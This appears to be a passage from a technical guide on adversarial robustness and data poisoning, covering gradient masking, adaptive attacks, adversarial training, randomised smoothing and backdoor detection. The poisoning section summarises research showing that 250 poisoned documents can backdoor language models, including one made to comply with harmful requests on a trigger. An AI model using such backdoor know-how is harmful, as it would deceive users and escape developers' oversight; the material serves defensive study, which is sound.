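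The usual cause of such failures is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers. A tiny change before rounding usually makes no difference afterwards, so the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then stays at its starting point, and the model appears robust in the test. Randomness inside a model can have a similar effect, because the gradient changes with every run. Extreme confidence can too, because the gradient of cross-entropy becomes too small for the computer to represent. An attacker can still succeed by using queries or by building adversarial examples on a substitute model.

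Athalye and colleagues described this problem systematically in 2018 and argued for adaptive attacks. In Talluri's account, they broke seven defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues showed that new adaptive attacks could still break many of those defences. People who design a defence have little reason to keep looking for an attack that defeats it.

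To design an adaptive attack, the attacker first works out how the defence stops ordinary attacks. If the defence uses JPEG compression, the attacker can compress the image when computing the model's answer but leave out the compression when computing the gradient. The compressed image is nearly the same as the original, so this gradient usually still points in a useful direction. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, much as the stop-sign attack averaged over photographs. If the defence includes a detector for suspicious inputs, the attack has to fool both the detector and the classifier at once.

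Gradient masking still misleads researchers. Talluri cites 2025 work by Li and colleagues, who found it in models trained with TRADES under certain settings, including some batch sizes and learning rates. Also in 2025, Kassis and colleagues re-examined diffusion purification, a defence that uses an image generator to clean each input before classification. Earlier tests had computed the gradient through the generator incorrectly and had run the random cleaning process too few times. Kassis and colleagues corrected both faults, and the defence then failed, even with a majority vote over several cleaned copies.

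AutoAttack doesn't adapt to a defence in this way. Talluri also reports that a newer attack by Guo and colleagues did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. For a model with an unusual defence, AutoAttack is a sensible minimum, and the tester should add at least one attack designed for that defence.

### Checking that the attacks worked

In 2022 Pintor and colleagues proposed "indicators of attack failure", signs in the course of an attack that something has gone wrong. Testers can look for several such signs without special software:

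| What to check | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Zero or close to zero for many inputs | Masking, or a rounding step in the model |
| Repeated runs on one input | Different answers or gradients each time | Randomness in the model |
| Error at each step | Still rising at the last step, or jumping up and down | Too few steps, or steps that are too large |
| Every input the attack tried | One fooled the model, but the attack returned a later one that did not | The library keeps only the last result |
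| Larger budgets | Robust accuracy stops falling | Masking, or a fault in the attack |
| Unlimited budget | The model still classifies some inputs correctly | Masking, or a fault in the attack |
| Black-box attacks | They succeed where white-box attacks fail | Masking |

The check with an unlimited budget is especially useful because the tester knows the right result in advance. With no limit, an attack could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so it should succeed on every input. Cinà and colleagues recorded this success rate for every implementation they compared. Foolbox's version of the Brendel and Bethge attack fooled their CIFAR-10 models on only about 40% of inputs, so a high robust accuracy under it would be very weak evidence that a model is robust.

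The same comparison showed how much the result can depend on the library. Cinà and colleagues took attacks from six libraries, and from the original researchers' code where available, and ran them against five CIFAR-10 models and up to four models for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. They kept the default settings for almost every attack. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per input, counting both predictions and gradient calculations.

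They scored the attacks by a measure they call optimality. For each input, they noted the smallest successful perturbation that any of the attacks had found. Together these give the results of an imaginary best attack. The optimality of a real attack on one model is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A\*)

where ρ is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best attack leaves no input correct. A is the area under the real attack's curve of robust accuracy from a budget of 0 to ε₀, and A\* is the same area for the best attack. An attack that always finds the smallest known perturbation scores 1, and an attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. The final score is the average over the models.

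APGD, the attack that AutoAttack uses twice, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code and 26% in ART when the budget applied to the sum of all pixel changes. When the budget applied to the change in each pixel value, the scores were 97.5% and 77.5%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the default number of random starting points, which was five in ART and one in the original. ART's version used up its 2,000 passes before it had tried the smaller budgets, so the gap would probably be smaller if a tester allowed more passes or set ART to a single starting point.

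The original code wasn't always better. On ImageNet, with a limit on each pixel value, the original APGD scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. AdvLib's version used the difference of logits ratio by default, and the original used cross-entropy. Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors that made some attacks crash, including one in Torchattacks and one in Foolbox. A poor default setting is harder to deal with than a crash because it still produces a believable figure.

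Testers who use ART can run the original AutoAttack package beside it and compare the results input by input. They can also check their set-up on a model with a known result. The model in the 50-image example has a published robust accuracy of 59.53% at 8/255 on the full CIFAR-10 test set. If a test on the same set gives 65%, the attack is too weak.

### The best published results

RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their robust accuracy at fixed perturbation budgets, with AutoAttack as the standard test. Croce and colleagues restrict the defences they accept so that one standard test is reasonably reliable. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same answer for the same input and contain no optimisation loop, because defences that break these rules often block gradient attacks without making the model much more robust. The maintainers also accept results from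 adaptive attacks by outsiders, and want to show each model's robust accuracy under the strongest attack so far.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the results for 186 models on the leaderboard in July 2026. These were the highest AutoAttack figures:

| Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 on each pixel value | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 on the square root of summed squared changes | 95.51% | 87.28% |
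| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 on each pixel value | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 on each pixel value | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The first figure conflicts with RobustBench's guide, which lists the same CIFAR-10 model at 73.10% and ranks a different one first at 73.71%. Most likely, someone found a stronger attack on the 73.10% model and the guide reports the lower result, while Bunzel used the result under AutoAttack alone, but neither source confirms this. Since robust accuracy is an upper limit, 73.71% is the safer figure to quote as the best for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

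The other three figures may be too high for the same reason. All four models in the table use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations inside a trained model and can thereby weaken the gradient. For the second CIFAR-10 budget, the guide again ranks the MeanSparse model behind one with a robust accuracy of 84.97%.

The newest model in Bunzel's collection dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may not include the latest research. The leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 was 65.87% in late 2020, and the record rose by about 8 points over the next four years. Even the leading model misclassifies about a quarter of small photographs when an attacker can change each colour value by 3% of its range.

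These results are weak evidence of how a model will handle other kinds of change. In an example from the guide, an undefended model classified 74.4% of 1,000 heavily fogged CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the model with 59.53% robust accuracy classified 31.1% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across the guide's full set of image corruptions, but a developer whose cameras work outdoors would need to test for fog separately.

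## Hardening a model against adversarial inputs

Libraries offer four main defences against adversarial examples. Adversarial training trains the model on inputs altered by an attack. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of each input and takes a vote over the model's predictions. Preprocessing cleans an input before it reaches the model, and detection flags inputs that look altered. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation lists more than 20 preprocessors and nine training methods, but the evidence for adversarial training is much stronger than the evidence for preprocessing.

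A developer who can retrain the model should usually start with adversarial training. Smoothing suits applications that need a proof of robustness and can tolerate the time it takes to compute. Preprocessing and detection are mainly for models that the developer can't retrain, and they work best against attackers who don't know about them.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the model's average error small on the training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the error on each example with the largest error an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget:

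min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. If J were close to zero even at the inner maximum, no permitted perturbation could fool the model on those examples, whatever method the attacker used. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD and lose the guarantee. Training then repeats five steps:

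1. Take a batch of training examples with their right answers.
2. Move each input to a random point within the budget.
3. Run several PGD steps against the current model.
4. Compute the model's error on the altered inputs, keeping the original answers as the labels.
5. Adjust the parameters to reduce that error, and go on to the next batch.

The attack has to start again for every batch because the model has changed. Step 5 treats the altered inputs as fixed, although they depend on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Real networks meet neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the error still fell steadily.

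Their CIFAR-10 model, trained with seven PGD steps at 8/255, had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% against a 20-step attack. The larger of their two network designs reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Black-box attacks were much less effective against the defended model. It was 86.0% accurate on adversarial examples made on an ordinarily trained substitute and 64.2% accurate on those made on an adversarially trained one.

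In their experiments, small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing useful and gave the same answer to every input, so a model may need to be larger before adversarial training works. Models trained with a single-step attack at a large budget learned to handle that attack's narrow range of examples but had no resistance to PGD.

### What adversarial training costs today

Bunzel measured the loss of clean accuracy by comparing robust models with ordinary ones. Where both had exactly the same architecture, the average loss was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, both at 8/255, and 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255. For a classifier that was 96% accurate, a loss of 7.9 points raises the error rate on ordinary inputs from 4% to about 12%. Papers on robust models rarely report this comparison, so a developer should train an ordinary version of the same model and measure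 the difference.

The best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 is 75.28% under AutoAttack, or 73.71% on RobustBench's stricter count, but a first attempt with a library will probably score lower. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a Python library that measures how a defence affects other risks. In one of the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training with a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255, raised robust accuracy from 9.1% to 38.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 83.3% to 70.7%.

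Training also takes longer. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, counts the passes through the network for each batch. Ordinary training needs one forward pass, which computes the answer, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Ten-step PGD training needs 11 of each, ten for the attack and one to update the model, so each batch takes roughly eleven times as much computation. Ten steps is still a common choice. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, uses ten in its standard comparisons.

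The increase in running time can be smaller. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports timings that imply an ordinary pass through the training set took about 5.5 seconds and each attack step added 2.6. At that rate, ten steps would make training take about six times as long. One likely reason is that an attack step needs the gradient only for the input, whereas a training step needs it for every parameter.

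Developers can also use fewer steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used ImageNet models trained with three steps, which take four pairs of passes. A single step from a random starting point takes two pairs, and the random start often avoids the failure that Mądry and colleagues saw. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) found that two or three steps did not consistently do better than one in models that predict the effects of actions, but this may not hold for image classifiers. ART includes a single-step method called "Fast is Better than Free". Talluri lists the 2020 model from that research at 43.21% robust accuracy and a 2023 model trained with more steps at 70.69%, though the newer model also benefited from a larger network and extra data.

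Longer training can make a model less robust to attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls significantly. Developers should therefore attack a held-out set of images at intervals during training and keep the version with the highest robust accuracy.

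*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that an adversarially trained model makes predictions as quickly as an ordinary one. However, there is no proof that it will resist a new attack. Its resistance also depends on the perturbation budget used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a model to recognize handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply against attacks with slightly larger budgets.

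More computing power may not close the remaining gap with human performance. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that matching humans on CIFAR-10 with the methods of the time would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. It also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. In a small study with volunteers, about 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels, so a classifier shouldn't be expected to assign those labels.

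### Randomised smoothing, step by step

Randomised smoothing is a certified defence: it comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the version that most later work builds on. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the input, and returns the class that the underlying model chooses most often. The procedure for one input is:

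1. Run 100 noisy copies through the model and note the most frequent class.
2. Run a much larger set of fresh copies, 100,000 in the original experiments, and count how many receive that class.
3. From the count, calculate p, a lower bound on the probability that the model gives this class under noise. Cohen and colleagues used a confidence level of 99.9%.
4. If p is 0.5 or less, abstain.
5. Otherwise return the class with a certified radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

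Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since 90% of a normal distribution lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. To obtain p = 0.9, about 90,300 of 100,000 copies must receive the top class, or 99 of 100 if only 100 copies are used.

The formula comes from asking how badly the model could behave. Adding a perturbation δ to the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. All that is known about the model is that it gives the top class to at least 90% of the original cloud. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to δ separates the other 10%, and it lies 1.28σ from the centre. As the cloud moves towards the boundary, the top class's share of the votes falls to

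Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). The argument assumes nothing about the network, so smoothing works with any classifier. Cohen and colleagues also proved that a larger radius can't be guaranteed from p alone.

The model needs training on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares training with and without noise for an older form of smoothing on CIFAR-10, with the budget applied to the sum of all changes. At a radius of 0.5, training with noise raised certified accuracy (the share of test inputs with a correct answer and a large enough radius) from 10.6% to 55.7%.

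More noise gives a larger certified radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used σ = 0.25 to certify 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3.0, they needed σ = 1.0 and certified 12% of images, with a clean accuracy of 44%.

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, so 1,000 images would have taken about 31 hours. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the model abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can force the model to abstain by making inputs that split the vote.

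*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and certification nearly ten times as fast. It replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a simplified local version of the model. Other methods avoid random sampling. *LipNeXt* (2026) limits how quickly the network's output can change as its input changes, so its certificates have no sampling error, whereas standard smoothing wrongly certifies an input in up to about 0.1% of cases. ART offers interval bound propagation, which follows a range of possible inputs through each layer of the network but becomes impractical for large models.

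### What a certificate leaves out

A radius of 0.64 is smaller than it may sound. It limits the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker could change one colour value by 163 of its 255 levels within this radius. If the change is spread over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, the radius allows only 2.9 levels each, well below the usual test limit of 8 levels (8/255). In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels it allows less than half a level each, and the stickers on the stop sign would fall far outside it.

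The certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. It gives only a distance within which the answer stays the same, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. If an attacker has already altered the input, the model can return the wrong class with a valid certificate. A model that gives the same answer to everything would receive a certificate for every input. Certified accuracy on labelled test data avoids this problem because it counts only correct answers, but it can't be measured in live use, where inputs have no labels.

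Cullen and colleagues add that the usual certificates don't cover small rotations or shifts of an image, and that attackers can use published radii to narrow their search for adversarial examples. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, and suggest that certification may currently be more "security theater" than security. That seems too strong when a developer knows the attacker's limits and reports certified accuracy at those limits, but it is a fair warning about products described as "certified".

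Certified accuracy is still useful beside an attack test because, for the same kind and size of change, it is a lower limit on the model's resistance, while robust accuracy under attack is an upper limit. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found gaps of up to 30 points between the two. Part of the gap came from using only 200 noisy copies for the certificates. The paper also made its attacks on a substitute model and measured robustness only on inputs that the detector had classified correctly, so the true upper limit is probably lower.

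### Preprocessing and detection

Preprocessing is meant to remove the perturbation before the model receives the input. Besides JPEG compression, libraries offer feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colour levels, and spatial smoothing, which replaces each pixel with a typical value from its neighbours. DefenseGAN and PixelDefend use an image generator to replace the input with a similar picture that looks more like the training data.

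A detector accepts or rejects an input without changing it. It may be a second classifier trained on clean and attacked inputs, or it may compare the model's answers on the original and preprocessed input. A large difference suggests that the original answer depended on details an attacker had added.

These defences are easy to distribute because they run outside the model. A maintainer can publish one function that works with thousands of models, and a developer can add it in a few lines without the training data or a new training run. The function can also protect a model supplied by another company. But attackers can download the same function, include it in their attack, and keep trying until they get past it.

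Many defences against adversarial inputs only masked the gradient and were later broken. Cohen and colleagues cite 2017 work in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. ART still includes thermometer encoding, total variance minimisation and PixelDefend, which Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 with attacks designed for them. Diffusion purification used a much stronger image generator, but it later failed too.

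A library may reasonably keep a broken defence because researchers need it for comparison. A defence's inclusion in a library is therefore no evidence that it works, and developers should look for adaptive attacks on it before they install it.

Detectors also produce false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs, and that one input in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would catch 90 of the 100 attacks and flag 4,995 normal inputs, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second, slower check, but not if it blocks a customer.

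Preprocessing and detection can still stop copied attacks and careless attackers with little overhead. Developers should test the model with and without these defenses, using an attack that takes them into account, and count only the protection that remains against that attack.

### When one defence affects another risk

A defence can change how a model responds to attacks the defence wasn't designed for. Waheed and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial training can increase privacy and fairness risks. In their own experiments, they studied model extraction, or stealing, and measured fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copied model and the original agree.

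As the training budget rose from 0.01 to 0.10, fidelity rose from 95.3% to 98.3% on census data and from 87.9% to 99.7% on face photographs. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 83.9% to 78.9% before rising to 86.8%. Waheed and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may make a model easier to steal by making it more predictable, but say this needs further study.

The evidence is weaker than the rising figures suggest. On the face photographs, the original model's accuracy had fallen to 66% at the largest budget. It may have been giving nearly everyone the same answer, which would make it easy to copy but of little value. The paper also does not report fidelity for copies of undefended models in this experiment. In another experiment, it reports 99.1% on census data and 86.5% on CIFAR-10, which is about as high as the fidelity for any of the adversarially trained models, or higher. The undefended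 models differed slightly between the two experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the defence made stealing easier on those datasets.

Results for attribute inference, in which an attacker guesses a hidden trait such as race or sex, were inconclusive. The largest change was for race in the face data, where the attacker's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 72.4%, but the uncertainty was almost as large as the rise.

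The clearest interaction in the study was a helpful one. Differentially private training, which protects privacy by limiting the influence of each training record, also reduced the success rate of a backdoor in a language model with three billion parameters. The rate fell from 98.9% to 2.0% when the backdoor was planted with 67 poisoned records. With 3,367 poisoned records, the backdoor still worked 98.6% of the time, so a developer who tested only the smaller attack would have badly overestimated the protection. The strict privacy setting used for these figures lowered clean accuracy by up to 7.6 points.

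Defences can also interfere with each other. Some owners identify stolen copies of a model by a "fingerprint" based on where the model switches between answers, and Waheed and colleagues cite work in which adversarial training defeated this method. Amulet can't yet test combinations of two defences that both act during training, so developers who combine them will have to rerun the tests for every important risk themselves.

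### Choosing a defence

The accuracy figures below come from image benchmarks and will differ for other data.

| Situation | Defence | Price in accuracy | Price in compute | What remains unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers may obtain the model, and the developer can retrain it | Adversarial training with about ten PGD steps | About 4 to 14 points of clean accuracy on average | About 11 times the passes in training; none extra in use | Larger or different kinds of change; new attacks, since there is no proof |
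| The same, with little computing power for training | Adversarial training with one to three steps from a random start | Also a loss of clean accuracy, and often lower robust accuracy | Two to four times the passes in training; none extra in use | The same, plus stronger attacks if the model has learned to resist only the training attack |
| Each answer needs a proof, and users can wait | Randomised smoothing | Clean accuracy of 67% on ImageNet with light noise and 44% with heavy noise, in 2019 | About 100,000 passes per certificate; 100 or more per ordinary prediction | Changes beyond the radius, rotations and shifts, and answers that were already wrong |
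| The developer can't retrain the model, and attackers are unlikely to study it | Preprocessing | Often small, but depends on how much detail it removes | Little for compression; much more for an image generator | Attackers who include the preprocessing in their attack |
| Staff or a second system can check suspicious inputs | Detection | False alarms on normal inputs | Usually one or a few extra passes per input | Attacks that fool both the model and the detector |
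| A wrong answer would gain an attacker almost nothing | None, with repeated tests as the model's use changes | None | The tests only | All evasion attacks |

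## Checking training data and models for poisoning

Adversarial training and randomised smoothing protect a finished model against altered inputs, but they don't show whether someone tampered with its training. Developers need separate checks for poisoning, and the attack libraries include few of them. Which check to use depends mostly on what the developer has access to.

| What the developer has | Checks | Main gap |
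|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Provenance records, review of labels | Poison from a trusted source, or with correct labels |
| The data and a model trained on it | Activation clustering, spectral signatures | A few poisoned samples among many clean ones |
| The data and the means to train many models | Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data | More poisoned samples than the proof covers |
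| The files of a downloaded model | Trigger reconstruction, weight analysis, language-model scanners | Triggers of a kind the check doesn't look for |
| Only a web service | Monitoring of inputs and answers | Any backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared |

### Raw data

A provenance record lists where each item of data came from, when the developer collected it, who labelled it and what happened to it afterwards. It can also hold a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code computed from the contents. If someone later changes the file, the hash in the record will no longer match it. A hash can't show whether the file was already poisoned when it arrived. The record is most useful when a developer learns that a supplier was compromised, because the developer can then find everything from that supplier, remove it and train again.

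Large datasets are hard to trace in this way. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government research programme on backdoors, recommends careful sourcing of data and provenance checks on models, but calls it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and third-party models it relies on. Data from a reputable source can also be poisoned. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public collection of text for training language models.

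Reviewing a random sample of labels catches crude label flipping. Suppose 300 of 10,000 pictures labelled "speed limit" show stop signs. A reviewer who looks at 100 of the pictures will find three mislabelled ones on average, and has a 5% chance of finding none. If the attacker mislabels just ten pictures, the chance of finding none is 90%.

Some poison has correct labels, so reviewers would miss it even if they checked every example. In Poison Frogs, a 2018 attack, the attacker takes a picture from one class, say a dog, and changes it slightly until a model's internal representation of it resembles that of a particular picture of a cat. The altered picture still looks like a dog and is labeled "dog". After training on it, the model tends to classify that picture of a cat as a dog.

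### Finding odd examples with a trained model

A developer who has trained a model on suspect data can use the model to search the data for poisoned examples. Before a neural network gives its answer, it turns each input into a list of numbers, the activations of its last hidden layer. Inputs from the same class usually have similar activations. If the training data includes a stop sign with a trigger patch and the label "speed limit", the model classifies it as a speed-limit sign because of the patch, so its activations often differ from those of real speed-limit signs.

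Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues published in 2018, looks for this difference in five steps:

1. Train the model on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations.
3. Sort the examples by label, and compress each list of activations to a few numbers.
4. Split each class into two clusters of similar examples.
5. Inspect any class in which one cluster is much smaller than the other or lies far from it.

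The clustering program always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the split alone is not evidence of poisoning. A class may also contain two legitimate groups, such as signs photographed by day and by night. To check for poisoning, the developer has to inspect the examples in the smaller cluster, or train a model without them and see which class it assigns them to.

The spectral signatures method, which Tran, Li and Mądry published in the same year, scores every example. Let rᵢ be the activations for example i in one class.

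1. Centre the activations by subtracting the class average: cᵢ = rᵢ − r̄.
2. Find the main direction v, of length 1, along which the centred activations vary most.
3. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction: sᵢ = (cᵢ · v)².
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The original method removes 1.5 times as many as the developer thinks an attacker could have added.
5. Train the model again on what remains.

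The method depends on the poison being numerous enough to determine the main direction. Suppose the activations of clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction, and a share p of the class is poison that sits a distance d away. The variance along the line between the two groups is then

1 + p(1 − p)d²

With d = 6 and p = 5%, the variance is 2.71, so v points towards the poison. The average score is about 33 for a poisoned example and 1.1 for a clean one, and removing the examples with the highest scores removes nearly all the poison. With p = 0.1%, the variance is only 1.04. In real data, some ordinary difference such as brightness will vary more than that, and v will point towards that difference instead. The poisoned examples then get typical scores, and the developer throws away unusual but clean pictures.

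ART includes both methods. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that both need the poisoned training set. Neither can therefore check a model whose developer hasn't shared the training data.

Developers can compare such methods with *BackdoorBench* (2024), a testbed for backdoor attacks and defences. It is meant to replace comparisons made under different conditions, which can unfairly favour one method. It has 20 attacks and 32 defences in one codebase, and the paper reports 11,492 tests of an attack against a defence, across five poisoning ratios, four models and four datasets. Those tests cover less than a quarter of the 51,200 possible combinations, so a developer should check that the intended one is included and look especially at results for the lowest poisoning ratio. In a very large dataset, even that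 ratio may amount to more poisoned samples than an attacker needs.

### How few poisoned documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger language models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this in October 2025 by training models from scratch with a fixed number of poisoned documents.

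The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random and ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

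Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was intended to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high for improbable text, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

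The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but 100 documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack was almost as effective on the largest model as on the smallest, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text.

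The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned a chat model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate.

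Given these numbers, outlier removal looks weak for pretraining data. Discarding the strangest 0.1% of the largest model's training text would remove 260 million tokens to catch 420,000 poisoned ones, and web text has no class labels to group it by. A gibberish filter might well catch this particular poison, because random tokens are conspicuous, but text that switches to fluent German would be harder to detect.

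Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe, so their results do not show that 250 web pages can compromise a commercial chatbot. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe earlier work in which three of four kinds of backdoor partly survived training for helpfulness and safety, but the attackers in that study had poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. Souly and colleagues also chose simple behaviours, and a more complicated one may need more documents.

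### Training on separate partitions and voting

Partition voting limits the effect of poisoned samples without identifying them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the version that later work builds on. A developer divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one classifier on each part, and has the k classifiers vote on every input. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes assigning each sample to a part using a hash of the sample and its label, so adding one sample never moves the others.

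Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a picture, with 35 votes for "stop", 10 for "speed limit" and 5 for other signs. One poisoned sample enters only one part, so it can corrupt only one classifier. The worst it can do is move one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which narrows the lead of 25 by two. The prediction therefore withstands

floor((35 − 10)/2) = 12 poisoned samples.

After 12 successful changes, "stop" still wins by 23 votes to 22, but a thirteenth could reverse the result. If the lead is an even number, the last change can produce a tie, and the method then returns whichever class comes first in a fixed list. If that is the other class, the guarantee covers one fewer sample.

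The 12 samples can be additions or deletions. Altering a sample counts as one deletion and one addition, because the altered version may end up in a different part. The proof works for any kind of poison, including correctly labeled samples. Its only assumption about how the classifiers learn is that training on the same data always gives the same result. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the proof also covers backdoors, as long as the attacker can't succeed just by adding the trigger to the input. An ordinary evasion attack can still fool most of the classifiers at once.

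Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added samples on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs. MNIST has 60,000 training images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000, so the guarantees hold against additions equal to about 0.8% and 0.02% of the training set. Photographs are harder than digits to learn from a few examples, so classifiers trained on small parts of CIFAR-10 make many mistakes, which splits their votes.

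Splitting the data into more parts lets the vote tolerate more corrupted classifiers but leaves each classifier with less data. When the attacker can change only labels, every classifier can learn from all the images but use only the labels in its own part. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets more from the same data by using each sample to train several classifiers. Large gains over these methods may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* argues that, if its conjecture holds, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when the classifiers need as little data as possible to learn.

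Partition voting suits small classifiers better than large language models. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, a prediction must lead by about 500 votes, which requires at least 500 models, each trained on no more than 1/500 of the text. A developer could instead split the data by source, so that everything from one website or contractor trains the same classifier. The required lead would then depend on the number of corrupted sources rather than poisoned documents, as long as an attacker can't pose as many sources.

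### Reconstructing the trigger in a downloaded model

Someone who downloads a model usually gets no training data with it, and a file scanner can't detect a backdoor in the parameters. One way to look for a backdoor is to search for an input change that would act as a trigger.

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, does this for image classifiers. It needs the model's internals and a small set of clean images. For each class t, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model put every clean image x into that class:

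minimise Σ J( f( (1 − m)·x + m·Δ ), t ) + λ·Σ|m|

Δ is the pattern of the patch. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and determines where the pattern replaces the image. J measures how far the model's answer is from t, and λ sets how much weight the search gives to keeping the mask small. The search uses gradients, much like an evasion attack, except that one patch has to work on all the images.

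It usually takes a large patch to make a clean model classify every image as a stop sign, because the patch has to outweigh the rest of the image. If the model has a backdoor to that class, a patch about the size of the real trigger is enough. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that works for each class and flags any class whose patch is unusually small.

Suppose a model has ten classes and the search returns masks with total sizes of 12, 70, 75, 78, 80, 82, 84, 86, 90 and 95. The median size is 81. The median distance from 81 is 5.5, which a standard correction factor of 1.48 raises to 8.2. The smallest mask is 69 below the median size, or 8.5 times the corrected distance. Neural Cleanse flags any ratio above 2, so it would report the class with the mask of 12 and show the patch it had found.

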